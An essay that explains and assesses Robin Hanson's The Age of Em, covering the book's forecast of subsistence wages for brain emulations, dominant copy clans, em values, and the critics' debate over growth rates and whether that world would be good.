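# The Values of Emulated Minds in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em, and Whether That World Would Be Good

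## The book, brain emulations and how Hanson makes his forecast

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson forecasts a society in which software copies of human brains do nearly all the work. Hanson calls these copies ems, short for brain emulations. They live mostly in virtual reality and earn little more than it costs to run them, and many exist for only a few hours. Hanson thinks this world does well by the standards people usually apply to distant futures. Several reviewers accepted much of the forecast but thought the same world terrible. They disagree with him more about what makes a life or a future worth having than about economics.

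Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. He also has master's degrees in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, which helps explain why the book covers both engineering topics, such as cooling pipes, and social ones, such as courtship. The revised 2018 paperback is 18% longer and adds sections on slavery, on what might come after the ems, and on "foom", the idea that a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib on the day the book first came out, called it "hard social science fiction". Writers of hard science fiction try to respect the known laws of physics, and Hanson tries to respect what social scientists know as well. Caplan also complained that the book reads like a diary and is hard to follow for anyone new to Hanson's thinking.

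### What an em is

To make an em, technicians would scan a human brain finely enough to record its cells and the connections between them. They would then build a computer model with the same connections, in which each model cell behaves like the cell it copies. A good enough model would respond to what it sees and hears much as the scanned person would have, so one could talk to it and offer it a job. The technicians would need to know what each type of cell does to the signals that reach it, but not how a brain produces thought, just as someone can move an old program to a new machine without understanding the program. The project therefore needs cheap computing power, very fine scanning and good models of brain cells, and Hanson allows that any of these could be the last to arrive.

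An em remembers the scanned person's life and has that person's skills and temperament. Hanson assumes that ems feel much as humans do, and he spends little time on whether they are conscious or whether an em is the same person as the original. Most earlier writing on emulation focuses on those questions, but Hanson wanted to know what sort of society ems would form.

Because an em is software, anyone with spare hardware can copy it, and the copy wakes with the same memories and habits as the original. The two then diverge as their experiences differ. All the copies descended from one scanned human form a clan. Copying greatly reduces the preparation needed per worker, because one em can spend years learning a trade, or a morning planning a project, and a thousand copies can then do the work. An em can also split off a "spur", a copy that does a short task, often of a few hours, and then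 ends or retires to a much slower speed.

Ems can also run at different speeds. If a computer runs the model a thousand times as fast, the em experiences a thousand seconds for every second of real time. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. An hour of experience therefore costs roughly the same anywhere in that range, and an em's speed depends on its job. Managers run fast so that they can coordinate more people. Retirees run slowly because each calendar year then costs very little.

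Finally, an em's owner can stop it without destroying it, since a stopped em is a stored file. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time, so an em restored after an accident would lose only its last few minutes. A work team could replace a depressed or lovesick member with a version from before the trouble, and a court could consult an old copy to learn what someone knew or intended. The same ability makes it routine to end one copy while a near-identical one carries on, and much of the moral argument over the book is about that practice.

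Hanson assumes that engineers cannot redesign an em, because the brain is too complex and they understand it too poorly. They can make only a limited set of "mind tweaks", small changes comparable to the effect of a drug. Ems therefore remain psychologically human, which lets Hanson apply findings about humans to them. Much of his forecast depends on this assumption.

### The method and the odds

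Hanson assumes that ems are cheap, then goes through one academic field after another, asking what its standard results imply about a world with them. He uses each answer to work out later ones and adjusts the details until they fit together. He chooses the option that looks clearly most likely, but when several look about equally likely, he tends to choose the one that is easiest to analyze.

One small example is how far apart ems can be and still talk comfortably. Conversation becomes awkward when the signal lags behind the speakers' reactions. A human takes about a tenth of a second to react, so an em running a thousand times faster can tolerate a delay of about a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometers in that time, enough for a round trip between ems 15 kilometers apart, which is Hanson's limit for a comfortable meeting between such ems in virtual reality. Ems who want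 to work together therefore crowd into a few dense cities. Dense computing produces heat, and Hanson gives about half of each city's volume to cooling pipes. Space travel has little appeal, since a six-month flight would feel like five centuries to an em running at that speed.

He also usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and his forecast of what happens if nobody intervenes depends on this more than it may seem to. He grants that a world government could keep wages well above subsistence by restricting copying, but he thinks the surveillance this would need is hard to manage.

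Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a technical roadmap for brain emulation in 2008, discussed Hanson's method in his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*. Hanson describes one future in enormous detail, whereas professional scenario planners usually write several contrasting ones to cover the range of what might happen. The danger is that each added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. Sandberg suggests reading the book as a vivid prototype from somewhere in the middle of a large set of similar futures. This is close to the view of Hanson himself, who put the chance of the exact scenario at "much less than one in a thousand".

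In 2016 he gave odds for a looser claim. He expected the analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without that condition. Taken at face value, the two figures imply about a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold, supposing that the analysis is useless if they fail. Hanson lowered the unconditional figure to at least 5% in the preface he reprinted in *Age of Em Paperback* (2018). For the analysis to be useful, he wrote, something like ems would have to be the first human-level machine intelligence, and he would have to be mostly right about what follows. He later raised the figure to 80%. By then he thought ems would stay competitive at many tasks for a long time whatever other software could do, and that the book would remain relevant even if they earned only a tenth of the world's income. It is hard to put much weight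 on any of these numbers, because there is no agreed test of when a forecast has been useful, and the jump from 5% to 80% came partly from a more generous idea of what would count.

### The em era in numbers

Hanson bases his forecast of the em economy's pace partly on a pattern in history. The number of human foragers doubled about every 250,000 years, the number of farmers doubled about every thousand years, and industrial output has doubled about every fifteen years. Each of these eras went through about seven to ten doublings before a much faster one took over. If the pattern holds, the next economy will double every few weeks or months and could give way to another after a year or two.

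Hanson concedes that three eras are little evidence for a trend, but he also argues from how quickly factories and workers can be produced. Factories today could produce their own mass in new equipment within weeks, but the economy grows more slowly because the number of workers can't increase nearly that fast. In an em economy it can, because a new worker is a new computer with a copied mind on it, so Hanson again estimates a doubling time of a few weeks. His round figure for the scenario is about a month.

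The typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed, so an em year passes in under nine hours and a century-long career takes about five calendar weeks. An economy that doubles monthly seems sluggish to such an em, since one doubling takes more than eighty years of its experience, and ems may well find their world more stable than people find ours. The whole era lasts one or two calendar years. At exactly a thousandfold speed that is one or two thousand years of experience, though Hanson speaks of several millennia. Many billions or perhaps trillions of ems live through it, nearly all of them copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the work.

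Ems do almost every job better or more cheaply than ordinary humans, so humans have to live on what they own. Their share of the world's wealth shrinks, but the total grows so fast that as a group they become rich. This does little to help people who have only their labor to sell. In Klein's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for an MIT research initiative, Hanson advised making sure beforehand that everyone has assets or insurance to cover their needs. He also told Klein that he did not know what would follow the em era.

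### How the timing premise has fared

Hanson guessed that ems would arrive within a century or so, but the date mattered less to him than the order. He expected other AI to be less than halfway to human-level abilities when ems arrived, which would leave a long period of high demand for em labor. He thought AI was progressing slowly and, at past rates, would take centuries to reach human level. When he announced a bet with Joshua Fox, he also argued that a mind, like a language or a legal code, has accumulated a huge number of parts that fit one another and their surroundings. Moving such a system whole onto a new base, he said, usually takes far less work than building a substitute from scratch. The two men bet at even odds on whether emulations or some other kind of AI would be the first to control more computing power than human brains do. The stake was whatever $3,000 in a stock index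 fund would grow to.

Others doubted the premise from the start. The Bayesian Investor blog's *Book review* said Hanson's shakiest assumption was that human-level intelligence is very hard to understand. He relies on it to argue both that other AI will advance slowly and that engineers won't turn ems into something quite different. Forecasters were harsher by the autumn of 2024, when 71 people had answered Matthew Barnett's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. They gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning that bet, which was similar to the earlier one.

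In late 2026, AI is far ahead of brain emulation, which has barely begun. AI has solved major open problems in mathematics, including Navier-Stokes (Goldsmith-Pinkham, *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, 2026). Jason Furman, who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, writes in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that he would take today's AI systems over 20 of its staff. No method can yet record every signal from every neuron in any animal's brain, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). The largest brain map to date, which Google Research announced in *A connectomics milestone* in September 2026, is of a fruit fly. The company Eon Systems has a simulated fly that walks and grooms itself but cannot form memories (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026).

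So other AI has come before ems. Hanson has not dropped the scenario; he gave a talk titled *The Age of EM* in 2026. Ems might still come later and work alongside other AI. But the society in the book depends on ems being the first cheap replacement for human workers, which now looks very unlikely. Hanson's other use of the same assumption is less affected. Engineers built today's AI by training large networks, without first working out how minds function, so its success doesn't prove that a brain is easy to redesign. But if ems appeared in a world that already had strong AI, that AI would greatly help anyone who wanted to redesign them.

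The moral question is whether a society of human minds that lived like this would be a good one, and a person can consider it without expecting such a society to exist. Something similar could also arise without ems. As Sandberg pointed out, the economic force behind the scenario is labor that its owners can copy, so that money turns almost directly into workers. That holds for other AI as much as for ems. Ems are easier to judge because they are assumed to have human memories and feelings, so one can consider how their lives go without first deciding whether an unfamiliar program feels anything (though Caplan, for one, does not grant that ems feel anything either).

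Hanson has been reluctant to lead with his own verdict on the world he describes. "I'm not advocating for this world," he told Klein. Some readers were disappointed that he would not say outright whether he loved or hated it. He replied in the paperback's preface that critics would use any such declaration to dismiss his analysis as biased. He also thought people would discuss values anyway, because he had given more than 100 talks on the book and every audience had raised the subject unprompted.

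## Why cheap copying leads to subsistence wages and a thousand dominant clans

Most ems in Hanson's forecast are poor, although their economy is enormously productive. He derives this from ordinary supply and demand. He made most of the argument more than twenty years before the book, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay for the magazine *Extropy* that calls ems "uploads".

When anyone can make more of something, its price tends to fall to the cost of making one more. Human labor has mostly escaped this since the industrial revolution, because factories can't make people. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this history with two formulas. Before industry, output was Y = A F(T, L), where A stands for technology, T for land and L for labor. Technology barely improved and land was fixed, so people multiplied until one more worker produced only enough to keep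 one person alive. In the industrial formula, Y = A F(K, L), land is replaced by capital (K), such as machines and buildings. Capital could grow faster than the number of workers, so labor became scarce and wages rose. Ems would end that scarcity, because factories could make them. Hanson calls the resulting wages "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can outgrow output.

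### From $100 an hour to $1

As an invented example, suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run, including hardware, energy and cooling, and contract lawyers earn $100 an hour. A firm that runs one em lawyer clears $99 an hour, so it and its competitors make more copies. If clients always spend a total of $100,000 an hour on contract law, the hourly wage falls from $100 with 1,000 lawyers to $10 with 10,000 and $2 with 50,000. An extra copy still covers its costs until there are 100,000 lawyers and the wage is $1. If clients wanted ten times as much legal work, there would be ten times as many copies, still earning $1 an hour.

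Actual wages would be somewhat higher than the cost of hardware. In io9's interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said the wage for a type of job has to cover the hardware, a share of the training cost, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. The training share is tiny. If training the first em lawyer costs $1 million, each of 100,000 copies has to pay back only $10 over its whole career. The extra for competition could be large at first, since an em lawyer with no em rivals could go on charging nearly $100.

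An em with legal rights would also have to agree to the copying. In the 1994 essay, Hanson imagines a lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she accepts if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. She may accept even if the copy starts out in debt for its own hardware, provided its wages cover the repayments and leave enough to live on. She keeps accepting such offers until the wage falls to her minimum. Even if most other lawyers refuse, their wages still fall, because the few who accept can fill the whole market with copies. Many of the rest lose their jobs while the total number of lawyers rises.

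In Hanson's argument, investors pay for copies as long as the copies earn more than they cost, so the em population can grow without anyone wanting more ems for their own sake. This answers an objection from Bill Woolsey, who pointed out in a comment on one of Caplan's posts for Econlib (2016) that Malthus relied on sexual desire to keep the population growing. People with birth control no longer have as many children as they can feed, and ems don't produce copies as a side effect of anything they enjoy. Woolsey had also asked, under Caplan's earlier review for Econlib, what all these ems would produce. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist. For ems that means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication lines.

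Brain emulation is not the only technology that could have this result. In an earlier growth model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson let machines of any kind take over human jobs one by one. At first they raise human wages, because people become more productive at the jobs that remain. Once machines do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. The economist Pascual Restrepo reached a similar conclusion about AI in 2025. In his model, as summarized in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker.

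### How low wages go, and why they are nearly equal

Hanson roughly estimates that this process will be nearly complete by the time 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful mind tweaks. He expects almost all wages to then be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, which is $4 an hour or less in the example. The number of competitors matters because if only a few people had been scanned, each could be far better than the others at something and charge a premium for it. With a thousand people and a thousand tweaks, the second-best candidate for any job is probably close behind the best. Hanson expects the tweaks to bring moderate gains, at most a doubling of IQ, before returns diminish. The threshold is a judgment, since nobody has data on tweaking an em.

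Rest also keeps the hourly wage above the hourly running cost. An em that runs around the clock at $1 an hour costs $24 a day. If it works twelve hours a day, it has to earn $2 an hour, and if it works eight, $3. A spur that works for eight hours and then ends costs $8, a third as much for the same work. Hanson told io9 that this saving is so large that most em workers would be short-lived copies. He estimates in the book that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, although employers lose whatever the spur would have learned from the task.

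Wages would also become nearly equal across jobs. Today a good lawyer earns more than a janitor partly because few people can do the lawyer's job well. Once a firm can copy the best lawyer as cheaply as the best janitor, neither is scarcer than the other. In a passage Caplan quoted for Econlib, Hanson writes that wages would still vary with the cost of training, but the premiums for being smarter, healthier or prettier would mostly disappear. Employers would then hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, since lawyers would no longer cost more. Some ems and clans would still own far more than others. Although each em would earn little, there would be so many of them that Hanson expects wages to make up a larger share of the world's income than they do today.

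He applies the same reasoning to slavery. Supply and demand can set the price of an em's work without determining who owns the em, but an owner gains little from an em that earns barely more than it costs to run. The argument is weaker for the transition, when people have a strong reason to want to own ems. In the example, the owner of the first em lawyer collects $99 an hour.

### How a thousand clans come to dominate

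A computer costs the same whichever mind runs on it, so employers want the mind that gets the most done. Suppose the best em lawyer drafts one contract an hour, and competition has pushed the price of a contract down to $1, just enough to cover an hour of hardware. An em that takes 5% longer earns about 95 cents an hour and can't pay for its hardware. A human lawyer who is 5% slower than a rival only earns a bit less, but nobody would run an em that slow.

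Reluctance has the same effect as slowness. Someone who would accept copying only at $2 an hour won't be hired in a market where others accept $1. Someone who insists on an eight-hour day costs 50% more per working hour than someone equally able who works twelve. Today a worker with such modest preferences would lose some income or a promotion, but among ems these preferences determine whether a mind has a billion copies or none.

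Hanson conceded in 1994 that few people who would make productive ems would now agree to work at subsistence wages. He thought this would hardly slow the process, because the unwilling would leave few copies and the willing would leave many. Investors would speed it up by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. But an em that made copies just because it liked having them around would become numerous for a while and then less common, because its copies would not earn enough. Hanson expected the winners to be those whose choices brought their line of copies the best long-run return, and he derives much of what ems value from this expectation.

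In the book, most wages go to the thousand most productive clans. If employers can choose among seven billion people, that is one person in seven million, and Hanson compares the typical em to an Olympic gold medalist or a head of state. The figure of a thousand is approximate. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he spoke of a few hundred people. According to Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he believes up to a thousand people would supply all the variety an em economy needs. Some variety is useful because, as he noted in 1994, a large family of near-identical copies might do badly in creative trades.

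Being scanned early would also be an advantage. The first ems would build up experience and a reputation before anyone else could compete, and if hardware were already cheap, copies of a few dozen people might fill almost every job. Hanson concluded that delaying the technology would make the outcome more unequal, because hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. In the book, latecomers still have some chance, because the first scans destroy the brain and are of people at the peak of their careers, while later scans are of younger people who learn better.

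Caplan thought all this was poorly supported. In another post for Econlib (2016), he wrote that the whole analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory covers that. He expected employers to choose the most robot-like people they could find. If he is right, much of Hanson's picture of em culture is wrong, but the wage argument still holds, because it requires only that some capable people are cheap to copy and will do the work.

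### What could keep wages up

Hanson says his wage forecast assumes that there are enough willing ems and that ems have not organized to avoid competing with one another. If either assumption failed, or if governments limited copying, wages could stay well above running costs.

A shortage of willing ems seems the least likely of these. One participant in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that in any sizable population some people would agree to be copied with almost no assurances about what would happen to the copy. Egoists who don't regard a copy as themselves are an obvious example. Once there are too many volunteers to easily agree to hold out for higher pay, refusals by other ems make no difference to the wage.

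Clans might be better able to keep wages up. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some clans would centralize decisions about copying so that their members didn't undercut one another. A clan that was the only supplier of contract lawyers could hold the wage at, say, $20. But other clans can learn law. Even if another clan's best lawyer takes 10% longer over each contract, it can do the work for about $1.10 plus training costs, which investors will lend it. To keep wages at $20, nearly every clan that could learn the trade would have to join the agreement and keep to it, though each could make a fortune by undercutting the others.

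Governments could limit the number of copies or set a minimum wage. Hanson told io9 that the higher the minimum wage, the more eagerly people would evade it by running hidden copies of themselves, and that stopping them might take draconian enforcement. A country that managed it would face competition from those that didn't try. If a permissive country's economy doubles every month, it grows about 4,000-fold in a year, and a country of the same initial size that restricted copying becomes a tiny part of the world economy. According to a comment on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, strict limits might keep incomes high in the nations that impose them, but not the global median. In his 2012 talk, Hanson said that only "very draconian intervention globally" could stop wages from falling.

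In the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, one participant proposed a gentler limit that would treat each family of copies as a single legal citizen, with a fixed number of votes and a basic income. A family could make as many copies as it liked but would have to support them all from its own share. Another participant replied that someone would have to protect the shares of families with few copies from more competitive families, and that any power strong enough to do this everywhere would amount to a world government. The proposal also wouldn't help the average em much. Unless families with many copies were rare, most ems would belong to them, and these families would have the least income per member.

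In 1994, Hanson advised politicians to tax ems and their copies and give the money to the people who lose out, rather than ban either. Total wealth would then grow faster than without ems, though more slowly than with no tax. He admitted in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

### The dispute over monthly doubling

The claim that restricting copying would put any country at too great a disadvantage depends on how fast an em economy grows. Caplan called Hanson's growth estimate the book's "single craziest claim". Hanson does not think the ems' speed adds much to growth. He bases his estimate partly on how quickly factories could duplicate themselves, and cites a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks.

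Caplan replied in his review for Econlib that real economies have hundreds of bottlenecks. Even zoning could slow growth drastically, as could shortages of natural resources or good locations. If ems did a crucial task badly, everyone would have to wait for humans to do it. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. In a shorter assessment for Econlib (2016), he wrote that the world economy would never double in a year, whatever happened with AI.

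Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, he wrote, but people eventually overcame them. He expects regulation and other obstacles to delay the em economy too, but the book is mainly about what happens afterwards. He also asked whether the obstacles would last if removing them might let a city or nation quickly dominate the world. Caplan responded on Econlib that faster change runs into more obstacles, so an economy that doubles every month has to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". Even if ems arrived, he thought one in a million was a generous probability for monthly doubling, and he predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree.

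Odds of one in a million are hard to defend. By Hanson's figures, farming cut the economy's doubling time about 250-fold and industry cut it nearly 70-fold. Going from fifteen years to one month would be a 180-fold cut, and anyone who dismissed jumps of this size would have been wrong both times. But Hanson calls the pattern a weak clue, and the parts of a 3D printer are far easier to make than the chips that ems would run on.

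A more recent estimate falls between Hanson's and Caplan's. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 report from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, considers how fast robots could build more robots if AI supplied all the thinking. It tentatively puts the doubling time at around a year with today's physical technology, "rather than a month or a decade". The doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks. These figures are for robots, not a whole economy, but if they are roughly right, Hanson's month is too fast for the early stages and Caplan's "never" is too strong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long disagreed with Hanson about foom, asked Caplan in a comment which part of the infrastructure no technology could double in a year. Caplan's posts list kinds of obstacles but don't estimate how much any of them would slow growth.

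Bottlenecks wouldn't leave ems much better off in any case. If factories couldn't make chips fast enough and hardware rented for $60 an hour instead of $1, em lawyers would earn about $60 and hand nearly all of it to the hardware's owners. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias describes this as an auction in which many ems would pay everything they earn for computer time rather than not run at all, so the price rises to what the most productive can afford. Human lawyers would be better off, since they could live on $60 an hour without renting hardware. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* similarly argues that humans could keep doing physical work for a long time if automating it takes too much computing. Shortages of other capital could lower wages further. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* notes that extra workers add less and less to output when slow-to-build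 capital such as railroads doesn't keep up.

Slower growth would matter more for the attempt to limit copying. If the permissive country's economy doubled every year instead of every month, it would take twelve years rather than one to grow 4,000-fold. Other governments would have time to notice and to bargain or threaten, and Hanson's case that such limits must fail would be much weaker.

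## What ems are predicted to value: work, clan, tradition, and little fear of ending

When about a thousand clans do most of the work, their founders largely determine what ems value. Employers can get ems who like their jobs by copying only people who already do. Hanson derives some of his predictions from this kind of selection. He bases others on what would make em organizations cheaper to run, or on how people today differ by age, income and occupation. The argument from selection is the strongest, but it covers less of em psychology than readers might assume from the book's long list of traits.

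### Work

Hanson expects ems to be workaholics who work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day (a day as the em experiences it). Long hours follow from the wage argument. The claim that ems love their work needs further support, because people also work long hours when they are afraid or have no alternative. Hanson thinks the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and he wrote on Overcoming Bias that threats of pain are "not remotely" what motivates them. An em that resented its job would also be more likely to turn down the next offer to copy it.

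These long hours have a precedent. In the same post, Hanson notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. That is roughly twelve hours a day, six days a week. Ordinary people can evidently keep this up for years, though few of those men had much choice.

Ems who work this hard may still remember plenty of free time. The blogger Scott Alexander, who accepts nearly all of the book's main forecast (as Hanson noted in the Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em*), describes one way to arrange this in his *Book review* for Slate Star Codex. One em takes every day off. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant vacation, yet 99.9% of the ems are at work. An em could also take its vacation at a thousand times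 its working speed, so that a week off would last ten minutes for its colleagues. This would use as much hardware as a slow vacation, since cost rises with speed, but it would hardly delay the job.

### The rest of the personality

For other traits, Hanson turned to research on who is productive today. He says in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, another post on Overcoming Bias, that he drew on dozens of such articles. He expects ems to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted, mindful and persistent, and seldom anxious. He also expects them to be married, religious and at their best in the morning. Like people who gain and keep power today, they would promote themselves more, flatter their bosses more and ask directly for what they want.

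Hanson's other main basis for these predictions is age. Most ems would be near their most productive age, which he puts at fifty subjective years or more. Older people today tend to lie less, commit fewer crimes, trust others more and prefer peace to excitement, so he expects the same of ems. The most productive age would vary by job. According to a passage Alexander quotes from the book, painters who work by experiment do their best work at about 46 to 52, and those who start from a concept at about 24 to 34.

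Hanson assumes selection so severe that even a trait weakly correlated with productivity could be noticeably stronger in ems than in most people. If productivity follows a bell curve, the best person in seven million is about five standard deviations above average. If a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with productivity, and this holds even among the most productive people, the typical em would be about one standard deviation above average on that trait, or higher than roughly 85% of people. With a correlation of 0.05, the typical em would be higher than only about 60%.

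But that relationship may not hold among top workers or in em jobs. Marriage might make people more productive by steadying them, or productive people might find it easier to marry. In either case, employers could use marriage as a clue when choosing whom to scan, but they would soon have better evidence from direct records of how much work each em gets done. They would still copy a brilliant contract lawyer who was single and irritable.

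### Clan and team

Two ems who split from the same original last year can each guess fairly well what the other would do in a difficult situation. Hanson infers that ems would trust their clans more than people today trust their families or even an identical twin. Clans could then do much of what banks, insurers, unions and political parties do now. A clan could lend a member money for training, bargain over wages, buy goods in bulk and vote as a bloc. It would also be legally liable for its members' actions, which would give it a reason to police them and strangers a reason to deal with them.

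A clan would also know how life had gone for millions of nearly identical people. Hanson imagines it using this knowledge to coach members through a voice in their heads. In an example Alexander made up, a copy of Elon Musk wants to ask out a copy of Taylor Swift. He looks up how such invitations usually go and finds that Swifts are receptive 87.35% of the time. Such advice would be less useful in a team with unusual customs.

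Clan members have the same skills, though, so they are also the easiest replacements for one another. Hanson expects clans to keep their members from arguing or competing. He thinks members would bond better if they mostly avoided meeting, with no more than one copy from a clan in any social setting. Favoritism would be a worse problem than it is in families today. An expert judging another clan's work might have thousands of copies with a stake in the answer, so ems might rely less on experts. The closest evidence comes from twins and families, which are far smaller than a clan of a million copies.

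An em's everyday sense of identity would come more from its work team than from its clan. Each large clan goes by a single name, such as "John", and everyone already knows what a John can do, so being a John doesn't distinguish an em from a million others. Hanson argues in the book chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) that clans would show off the abilities their members share, while individual ems would try to show that they are able, loyal teammates. In jobs that need many identical teams, employers would copy a whole team at once. Its members would socialize mainly with each other and would end or retire together. Each new copy of the team would soon develop its own culture.

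Some of this loyalty would come from monitoring. Ems would agree to enter occasional simulations that they can't tell apart from reality, so an em offered a bribe would have to consider that its employer may be testing it. It may refuse the bribe for that reason alone.

### Farmers, foragers and falling income

Hanson expects ems to be more religious and more respectful of rank and duty than people in rich countries are today. This prediction rests on his theory of how farming changed people, which he began to set out in October 2010 in *Two Types of People*, a post on Overcoming Bias. In his account, foragers work fewer hours, travel more and are relaxed about sex. They dislike inequality and want everyone to have a say in group decisions. Farmers work longer at duller tasks and stay faithful to their spouses and communities. They accept hierarchy, care about honor, and believe in gods who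 punish wrongdoing. Hanson thinks this contrast also describes much of today's division between liberals and conservatives.

People lived as foragers for far longer than they have farmed, so forager ways feel more natural to them. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that the ten thousand years since farming began were long enough for cultures to adapt, but too short for genes to adapt fully. Farming societies therefore needed strong pressure to make people behave like farmers: religion, demands for conformity, and the threat of exclusion, which could kill a family already close to starving. Industry made people richer, so the threats lost much of their force and people drifted back toward forager habits. Hanson says school and work are exceptions, where people still accept being ranked and ordered about because industrial incomes depend on it.

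Hanson supported the part about fear in another 2010 post, "Fear Made Farmers", reprinted in Arjun Panickssery's collection *Our Past*. The post cites a review of more than 175 experiments, which found that people reminded of death tend to hold more firmly to their culture's norms. He reasons that such pressure works best on the poor, for whom death is a more immediate threat.

In the book, Hanson adds evidence from surveys of values around the world. The answers vary mainly along two independent axes. Along the first, countries such as the United States emphasize small families, achievement and dominance, while countries such as Russia emphasize the larger community, humility and dependability. Along the second, people in poor countries put more weight on conformity, religion, marriage, patriotism, hard work and authority. People in rich countries put more weight on self-direction, tolerance,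 pleasure and leisure. Hanson identifies the poor end of the second axis with farmer values and the rich end with forager values.

Because em incomes are near subsistence, Hanson expects ems to move back toward the values of poorer societies. They would care more about honor, order, hierarchy, religion and work, and less about sharing, consensus, travel, leisure and variety. Shared rituals would return, perhaps with more group singing. These changes would partly reverse the habits of the present era, which Hanson calls a "dreamtime" because wealth lets people behave in ways that will not survive evolutionary selection.

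Hanson made another argument in 2010 that depends less on income. People took fairly quickly to farming, though it felt unnatural, and ems would have to adapt to their own way of life similarly. Tools that helped farmers adapt, such as religion and honor, might also help ems. Religious ems, he suggested, might more easily accept deletion when a better version came along. A commenter on Overcoming Bias doubted this, arguing that religious people are less accepting of death than the stereotype suggests and that some would worry about damnation. In the book, Hanson grants that traditional religions would have to clarify what death means for a copy and who answers for a copy's sins.

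Sex is his main exception. Ems don't need it to reproduce, so he expects them to leave it more to individual choice and to keep a forager's relaxed attitude. He also expects most ems to be married, but a society of mostly settled couples can still be tolerant about sex. Some ems might use mind tweaks to reduce their sex drive and save time.

Caplan objected in his review for Econlib (2016) that income barely correlates with conservatism. Rich people and rich societies, he wrote, are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he had just cited studies comparing nations and had explained what sort of conservatism he meant. Caplan answered on Econlib that people mainly use the word in a different sense, so Hanson's use of it is confusing.

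Caplan's objection doesn't affect most of the prediction, because farmer values are largely about religion, marriage and authority, and he agrees that the rich are more liberal on social questions. But if the rich are more conservative about economics, poor ems should want more redistribution than people do now, whereas Hanson expects them to value sharing less.

Comparisons between countries also can't show what happens when the same people become poor. Poor and rich countries differ in much besides income, and the founders of the leading clans would be highly successful people who grew up in an industrial society. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias suggested checking whether American frontier settlers, who were richer and healthier than farmers in Europe, became more like foragers. That would be a fair test of the effect of rising wealth, but the prediction about ems also requires that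 falling wealth makes people more like farmers, even when they start out richer than any farming society ever was.

The bigger difficulty is that poverty would be less frightening for ems. Hanson suggested in 2010 that low em incomes might help fear enforce social norms again. But poor farmers had reason to fear hunger and disease, which ems don't suffer, and by his account ems also worry little about ending. In a 2017 post, also reprinted in *Our Past*, he revised the theory to say that people become more forager-like when their surroundings are both richer and safer. Ems are poorer than people today but physically much safer, so it is hard to tell whether the revised theory implies that they would be more or less forager-like. They could still fear losing their jobs or their clan's support, but we can only guess whether that would make any of them devout.

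Some of Hanson's other evidence doesn't point toward tradition either. He expects ems to be more open to new experience because they are older, but in his 2017 post he links openness to the political left, which he associates with forager values. He also expects em teams under stress to swear at and insult each other, as such teams do today, although he describes farmers as the polite ones.

### Spurs and the fear of ending

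When a spur ends, its original never finds out what the task was like. Hanson thinks ems deciding whether to end a spur would ask, "Do I want to remember this?" rather than whether they want to die. This prediction leaves open whether they would be right to see it that way.

Selection is a strong reason to expect this attitude. Spurs are much cheaper for short tasks, so a clan that refuses to make them would lose most of that work to clans that don't mind. As Alexander points out in his *Book review*, the forecast hardly depends on whether the attitude is correct. Some people would hold it, and they would be the ones to volunteer.

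Agreeing to make a spur is easier than being one. An em might sincerely accept the plan in the morning, and the spur might feel quite differently with ten minutes left. Employers would notice, because a frightened spur works badly, and they would stop hiring from that clan. So selection should favor people who stay calm to the end, but nobody knows how common they are, since no human has been in that position. The nearest human experiences involve losing memories, and Alexander mentions an essay of Hanson's with the title *Is Forgotten Party Death?*

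Many spurs would last about an hour, a figure Hanson gets from research on fatigue. According to a passage that Alexander quotes, mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest. An hour of work therefore lowers performance by about 6%, so a worker needs about six minutes of rest to recover, but a spur that ends after an hour doesn't.

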